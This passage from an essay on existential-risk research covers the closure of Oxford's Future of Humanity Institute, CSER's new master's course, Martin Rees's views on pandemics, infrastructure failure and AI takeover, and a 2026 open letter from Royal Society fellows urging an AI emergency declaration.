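Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds in 2020, announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, but he also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Support from eminent outsiders did not make up for poor relations with the faculty that employed FHI's staff.

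CSER has lasted longer and now runs a master's course in global risk and resilience. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reports that about 30 students from 14 countries graduated from the new course in July, and that the centre plans to take its first PhD students in the autumn of 2027. Its director, S. M. Amadae, favours studying risks together because they overlap. A volcanic eruption, a nuclear winter and a changing climate can all cause food shortages, so one precaution may help against several of them. The editors of the 2008 volume gave much the same reason for their book. But Feder counts only a handful of centres that work on several existential risks at once, and Rees calls them "a small step".

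At 84, Rees still talks about "error or terror". He told Feder that his worst fears were an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the networks that carry electricity and the internet. He has been less worried about machines taking over. He told Keen On America he was "very skeptical" of such scenarios and thought the danger lay in our dependence on systems whose failure could bring society down within two or three days. That is hard to reconcile with his line on the jacket of *Superintelligence*, unless he meant only that the idea deserved consideration. He also doesn't assume that humans should stay in charge for ever. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* is an interview about intelligent machines as our successors, and its title has him saying that "we should step aside" if they are conscious.

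Many other scientists are now more alarmed about AI than Rees is. On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about the pace of AI development. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern" for humanity and civilisation, and said that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Gioino reported in *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (2026) that King Charles warned the heads of leading AI companies of "existential dangers" at a meeting in Scotland that same week.

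Kovalenko (2026) explains in *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI* that the mathematicians want the Royal Society to publicly call the situation an emergency and use its authority to convince the government and the media. This is much more than Rees offered as President in 2008, when he recommended a book without committing the Royal Society to anything in it.
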